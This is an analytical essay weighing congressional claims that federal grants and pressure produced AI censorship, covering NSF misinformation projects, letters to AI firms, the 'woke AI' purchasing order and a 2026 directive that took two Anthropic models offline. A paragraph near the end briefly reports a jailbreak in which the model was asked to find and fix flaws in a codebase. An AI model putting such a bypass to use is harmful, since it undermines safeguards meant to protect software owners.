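Course Correct, a project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, received $5.75 million. Its dashboard for journalists, health organizations and election officials used machine learning to find networks where false claims were spreading and identify who was sharing them, with a special interest in "vaccine hesitancy" and "electoral skepticism." Michael Wagner, who worked on the project, told The College Fix that it "censors exactly no one." The university later renamed it Chime In and said that it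 avoided content moderation and used sponsored posts to show verified facts to people who needed them. The Federalist objected that this could fill the targeted channels with left-wing material. That's a fair worry about federally funded persuasion, and tracking who shares doubts about an election is unattractive whatever the system does next, but sponsored posts that answer a claim don't remove it.

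MIT's Search Lit received $750,000 to teach people to recognize misinformation. Its researchers thought some groups were especially vulnerable, including conservatives, minorities, older adults, rural Americans and military families. One project proposal described people who hold the Bible and the Constitution sacred and prefer reading primary sources to trusting experts. Gaetz attributed this description to MIT, and Jordan told the audience that such people were the problem "according to the National Science Foundation," but a grant applicant, not the foundation, had written it.

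The condescension offended members who had served in the military, such as Greg Steube of Florida. Several of them also interpreted a line about moderation being too slow as a plan to block speech before anyone could post it. Thomas Massie imagined a keyboard that wouldn't type. But the staff's own report described Search Lit as an educational tool, which couldn't stop anyone from posting.

The fourth project was Co-Insights, by Meedan, a nonprofit that makes fact-checking software. The project also received $5.75 million. People in Asian American and Pacific Islander communities could forward a suspicious message to a tip line and get back a fact-check or context. Meedan said its tools were "opt-in" and only added information.

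Meedan's pitch to the NSF was broader than that description. Meedan said it was already using AI to monitor 750,000 blogs and articles a day, and it advertised its relationships with messaging services such as WhatsApp. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Meedan's slides listed "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as a kind of misinformation. The example was a complaint that the New York Times had overlooked hate crimes by Black people against Asian people. People can disagree with that complaint, but it is media criticism and does not belong on a list of falsehoods. This is probably the best evidence in the Track F files that researchers could let political opinions slip into a technical category.

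Some of the other material looks less sinister in full. In November 2022 Scott Hale, Meedan's research director, wrote to the NSF about a "dream world" in which researchers could work with all the content that platforms had removed. In the longer passage quoted by the Washington Times, he wanted researchers to run code on the data "without ever having direct access" to it, to produce overall statistics and compare detection methods. The newspaper presented this as a larger censorship network, but Hale was describing a research archive of posts that platforms had already removed. The staff's suspicion isn't baseless, because better detection methods could help a platform remove more posts later.

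### Did the tools remove anything?

Nobody at the hearing named a post that a platform had removed with one of these four tools. The staff wrote that the tools "can be used" to restrict viewpoints, that WiseDex "could" assess what people posted, and that the projects "threaten to help create" a system of censorship. Katelynn Richardson, the Daily Caller News Foundation reporter who had broken much of the story, similarly told members that the algorithms open up "the potential" for broader censorship.

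The gap may partly reflect what the staff were allowed to see. Lawmakers said in February 2024 that the NSF had handed over only about 300 pages and was stonewalling them. The agency had also treated critical reporters badly. Michael Pozmantier, who ran the program, told six universities in February 2023 that it wasn't answering people who wanted to attack its work, and advised them to do the same. Planning notes included suggestions that researchers call their projects "pro-democracy" and use sports metaphors. Officials and researchers discussed a blacklist of media outlets, though at least one Michigan researcher objected because of how it would look.

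The February report argues convincingly that an agency that pays for tools to judge what's true should be able to answer a reporter's questions about them. But officials may hide from hostile coverage because they fear it, whether or not they've done what it alleges.

In 2025 an NSF spokesman told The Federalist that the agency "plays no role in content policies nor content regulations." He said that Track F responded to requests from Congress, made partly in the IOGAN Act, a 2020 law to support research on manipulated content such as deepfakes. That purpose fits some of the program's work better than it fits a dashboard about vaccine hesitancy. The spokesman also said that the program had made no awards since 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the six $5 million grants of 2022 unless those count as continuations.

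Norman Eisen, a Brookings Institution scholar and the Democrats' witness, defended the general principle behind the grants at the hearing more than the four projects themselves. He thought much of the staff's evidence concerned "legitimate sponsorship of scientific and technological research," and that the First Amendment lets the government support such work and tell AI companies its views. But the staff had released their report that day, and Eisen admitted he had reviewed it only quickly. When Gaetz pressed him on the MIT proposal, he asked to see the full documents and the committee's unreleased interviews.

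Fang's answers to Darrell Issa, a California Republican, are more useful, because Fang was a majority witness who thought government censorship was a serious problem. Issa wanted him to agree that an NSF grant can abridge speech just as a law can, and Fang said that "the potential is there." Issa then asked whether Track F projects were by definition using federal dollars to decide what people hear, and Fang said only that the concern was there. When Issa tried a third time, Fang agreed, but only "if there is evidence" of the government using these contracts to censor Americans. Issa replied, "Clearly, clearly there was," and turned to another witness without giving an example.

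Fang's condition fits the law. He reminded Issa that the government can't censor by proxy, a principle that courts often trace to *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973). Mississippi had lent free textbooks to students at private schools, including schools that excluded Black children, and the Supreme Court held that a state may not encourage private parties to do what the Constitution forbids the state to do. Because *Norwood* involved actual discrimination, the same argument about Track F would require showing that a project had suppressed speech, or at least that a platform had used the project's tool to do so.

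### The Global Engagement Center and Logically

The staff had two further examples from outside the NSF. The Global Engagement Center was a State Department office for countering foreign propaganda. In 2021 it gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites for advertisers. Lukianoff complained at the hearing that the group's list of the riskiest American sites included the New York Post and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Such a rating can cost a publisher money, a more concrete harm than anything in the Track F files. But the group relied on human judgment as well as software, and the award was small and meant for work against foreign disinformation.

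Logically is a British AI company that worked for the UK government during the pandemic. According to Fang, it monitored legitimate criticism of lockdowns and boasted of a partnership with Facebook that let it automatically suppress and label whatever it considered misinformation. If the boast was accurate, Logically came much closer to AI-powered censorship than WiseDex did, because a company with government contracts was affecting what people could see on a major platform. But Fang's example involved the British government, and he did not say that American officials had paid for the work or asked Facebook to accept it.

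## What became of the inquiry and the report's proposals?

### The letters to 16 companies

On March 13, 2025, Jordan wrote to the 16 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, looking for evidence of the coercion his staff had alleged three months earlier. He asked for records from January 1, 2020, to January 20, 2025, the day Biden left office, and gave the companies until March 27. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* quotes the main request, for everything about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs or outputs. That included training data, messages to and from the Biden administration, and the companies' internal discussions of those messages. AppleInsider reports that Jordan also wanted exchanges with foreign governments working with the United States.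 He did not write to Elon Musk's xAI, which hadn't signed the commitments.

These letters were requests, though several news outlets called them subpoenas. A subpoena is a legal order, and the House can hold someone who defies one in contempt. In the letter to OpenAI, Jordan asks for documents but does not order the company to produce them. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index of its correspondence, the word "subpoena" appears in eight items from February 26, 2025, and one from March 6, but in none of the 16 from March 13. The legal news service MLex correctly reported that day, in *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025), that Jordan "wrote to" the companies. Engadget, AppleInsider and The Verge, in *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke*, made the mistake, perhaps because Jordan had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier.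 A company could ignore the March 13 letter without breaking an order, but it had to expect that a subpoena might follow.

The committee doesn't seem to have published any findings from these documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Reports* list, whose latest entry is from July 1, 2026, has no title about them. An email from an AI company could still appear in a report on another subject, and the companies may have sent very little. But the committee can publish quickly when it has findings. It subpoenaed eight technology companies about foreign censorship in February 2025, and that July it released a report on the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law regulating online platforms. More than 15 months after the deadline for the AI letters, it had released nothing comparable on Biden officials and AI developers.

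By then the committee was mostly interested in foreign regulators. It published a second report on Europe in February 2026 and a third on Brazil in April, and Jordan wrote to Australia's online safety commissioner and sought a briefing from a British official. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, this time including xAI, that they were under subpoena for their communications with foreign regulators. OpenAI was also among them, so it did eventually come under subpoena, but over what foreign governments had asked of it. A European official had reportedly said that colleagues were switching to auto-deleting messages. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the companies had already handed over thousands of documents.

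### Bias, misinformation and "woke AI"

The staff's first recommendation was that government stay out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias in AI. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, about a month after the report came out. Little of the credit for that belongs to the report, because Republicans had already promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform. On the same day, Trump signed a separate order barring federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech.

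In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration came closer to what the staff had asked for. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. The staff had complained about the references to misinformation, and removing them from voluntary guidance leaves officials one fewer way to suggest what a model shouldn't say.

But Trump signed another order the day the plan came out, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which gave officials a new interest in what models say. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires models to be factually accurate and honest about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.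 The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, apparently a reference to Gemini. The White House budget office issued instructions for agencies that December. Vendors can meet much of the requirement through disclosure, such as documents on how their models work and how people may use them.

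In July 2025 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of the leading AI companies and urged them to resist the order. He argued that Republicans had spent years condemning Biden officials for pressuring technology companies and were now using federal contracts to push those companies toward their own political views.

Defenders of the order reply that the government may choose what it buys, which is a good but limited argument. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarize benefit claims has good reason to reject one that invents facts or lectures people. The order also says that government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and developers remain free to sell a different product to everyone else.

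The Supreme Court has limited this kind of freedom, though. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it held that the government could not require groups that took federal AIDS money to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded program. By analogy, the purchasing order is easier to defend if it covers only the models agencies use than if officials use it to change what the public gets. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a developer can cheaply write separate instructions for a government version, but training a separate model is expensive. Government contracts are also large enough to matter to developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

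The reply is therefore better as a legal defense than as an answer to Markey. In 2024 Jordan's staff argued that companies with business before the government will change their products to keep it happy. A federal contract is such business, and a company can tell what would please this administration from an order that names one side's ideas as dogma. Anyone persuaded by that reasoning about Biden should be persuaded by it here too.

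Techdirt, a blog about technology and law, made a similar charge against Jordan, arguing that his pressure on companies was the kind of government interference he said he opposed. Congress needs documents to investigate, and the March 2025 letters didn't ask anyone to change a model's answers. But a company that gets a demand for five years of internal discussions about moderation might reasonably decide to moderate less, or at least to put less in writing, and Jordan's staff called this kind of influence pressure when it came from the White House.

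### Grants and foreign partners

Policy changed abruptly on the report's second recommendation, to stop funding research related to censorship. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe protected speech. It canceled about 400 grants in the first round, many of them on diversity or misinformation.

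Jordan's staff probably had some influence on the cancellations, more through their February 2024 report on the NSF than through the December one. Others were also pushing for them. Trump's January order against censorship also covered federal spending, and in February 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that he considered ideological. The cancellations may have had little effect on the projects that started the argument. The larger Track F awards dated from 2022 and were meant to last two years, so most of that money had probably been paid out already.

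Besides tools for removing posts, the new policy could rule out research on how false claims spread or how to answer them. Canceling a grant because of its subject, even to stop funding censorship, can itself raise a free-speech question. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered several agencies, including the NSF, to restore grants to University of California researchers. She thought the cancellations of diversity research were probably viewpoint discrimination. Her reasoning doesn't automatically extend to misinformation grants, and the government has wide freedom to decide what research it pays for.

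The third recommendation was to avoid working with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI, and Vice President JD Vance said American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that censorship and regulation had been practiced "under the guise of national security." The center's new duties included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, nearly the opposite of the alignment with Europe that the staff had feared.

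Technical cooperation continued. The United States remained in the international network of AI safety institutes, which later dropped "safety" from its name. Britain's institute and the U.S. government both tested the safeguards on an Anthropic model in 2026, before its release. None of this contradicts the recommendation, which was about regulation, and testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack has little to do with anyone's opinions.

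### Government access to new models

The staff's fourth recommendation was to avoid needless regulation that gives officials leverage over developers. For its first year or so, the Trump administration seemed to agree. In a December 2025 order, it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

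Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners." Officials would help choose these partners, who may get the models well before the public does. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

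In 2024 the staff had treated early access as a sign of government control. In a passage that Hageman quotes approvingly, they complained that companies were "even allowing the government to inspect new AI models" before release. They meant the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the AI Safety Institute, under which the institute could only suggest changes. The 2026 order is narrower in one way, because its test covers hacking rather than AI safety in general. But unlike the 2024 agreements, it puts the NSA in charge of a secret threshold and gives officials a say in who uses a model first.

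How voluntary this was came into question ten days later. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A U.S. official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company complied by switching both models off for everyone.

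The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

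Anthropic announced on June 30 that Commerce had relaxed the controls. At the same time, and perhaps in return, the company promised to give federal authorities early access to new models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk an open fight.

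OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now deciding which companies got early access to the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

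Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. He makes his fullest case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments.

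Conner works for an organization that opposes Trump on most things, but some on the right had reached the same conclusion months earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an approval system that is voluntary in name only. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that any checkpoint for new models would become a political tool for whoever controlled it next, which is more or less the point of the fourth recommendation by Jordan's staff.

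The legal basis was also thin. The order cites no authority from Congress to require permits, and Just Security, a law and policy site, expected courts to block any attempt to require them without that authority. Commerce based the Anthropic directive on export rules. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls these a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items.

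On the public evidence, this doesn't appear to be censorship. Officials restricted who could use two models and gave a security reason. Nobody has shown that they asked for different answers about politics, and Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to complain, didn't say they had. Its promises to the government were about testing and jailbreaks. Lutnick did say the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests, which is a vague term but probably referred to security.

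Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials issued the June directive because they were worried about safety or because they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Pentagon had already tried to blacklist Anthropic over its limits on military use. If the directive was also retaliation, the free-speech problem would again be punishment of the company rather than control over what its models tell users.

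Conner finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. That is a fair worry, but like the argument Jordan's staff made in December 2024, it is a warning about what officials could do with their leverage, and it deserves the same skepticism. The Trump administration has shown more leverage, though. It took two models off the market with one letter, while the Biden White House had pledges and a remark about levers, and no model went offline because of them.

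This makes procedure more important. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a precedent for what these could look like. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film-censorship system because it lacked safeguards, and said a censor had to act quickly, get a prompt court ruling and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic got a letter without specifics on a Friday evening. Safeguards like those in *Freedman* would let a judge check whether a security order was really about security.

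The index of letters from Jordan's committee, which runs to July 22, 2026, lists none about the Anthropic restrictions or the access framework. Jordan may have raised them privately, but the Biden pledges, which were much weaker, had prompted 16 public letters.

### The bills

The two bills the staff endorsed expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, 16 days after the report came out. Neither had received a vote on the House floor.

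Rep. Harriet Hageman has carried on Dan Bishop's idea of letting people sue. Her First Amendment Accountability Act would allow suits against federal employees who infringe on free speech, and on June 11, 2026, she introduced a version for AI, the Preventing AI Censorship Act. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), says the December 2024 report "found" that the Biden administration was coercing developers. The report's headings make that claim, but its text doesn't establish it. The announcement also says the bill carries out Trump's March 2026 AI framework, which asked Congress to stop federal agencies from coercing AI providers over content and to give people a way to seek redress.

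The bill fits "censored AI" much better than the two earlier ones did. It would let a citizen sue a federal employee who got an AI provider to change a model's answers, training data or weights because of a viewpoint, to cut off a user for their politics, or to hand over a user's prompts so that the government could punish lawful speech. The bill is also stricter than the Constitution. Under *Vullo*, officials may try to persuade a company as long as they don't threaten it, but the bill also covers those who merely "induce, or encourage," so plaintiffs would not have to prove coercion, which is hard to do. They would still have to show that an official's request caused their injury. The word "encourage" is also vague, which could make officials afraid to point out an ordinary factual error.

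Read literally, the bill might also cover Trump's purchasing order. An official who offers a contract only if a model stops favoring diversity programs is arguably inducing the provider to change the model's answers because of ideology. Hageman's office cites the order as support for the bill, presumably because it sees the order as removing a bias rather than adding one. A court would have to decide whether the bill makes that distinction.

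The Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic the day after Hageman introduced the bill. The bill probably wouldn't have covered it, since the directive excluded people by nationality, not opinion.
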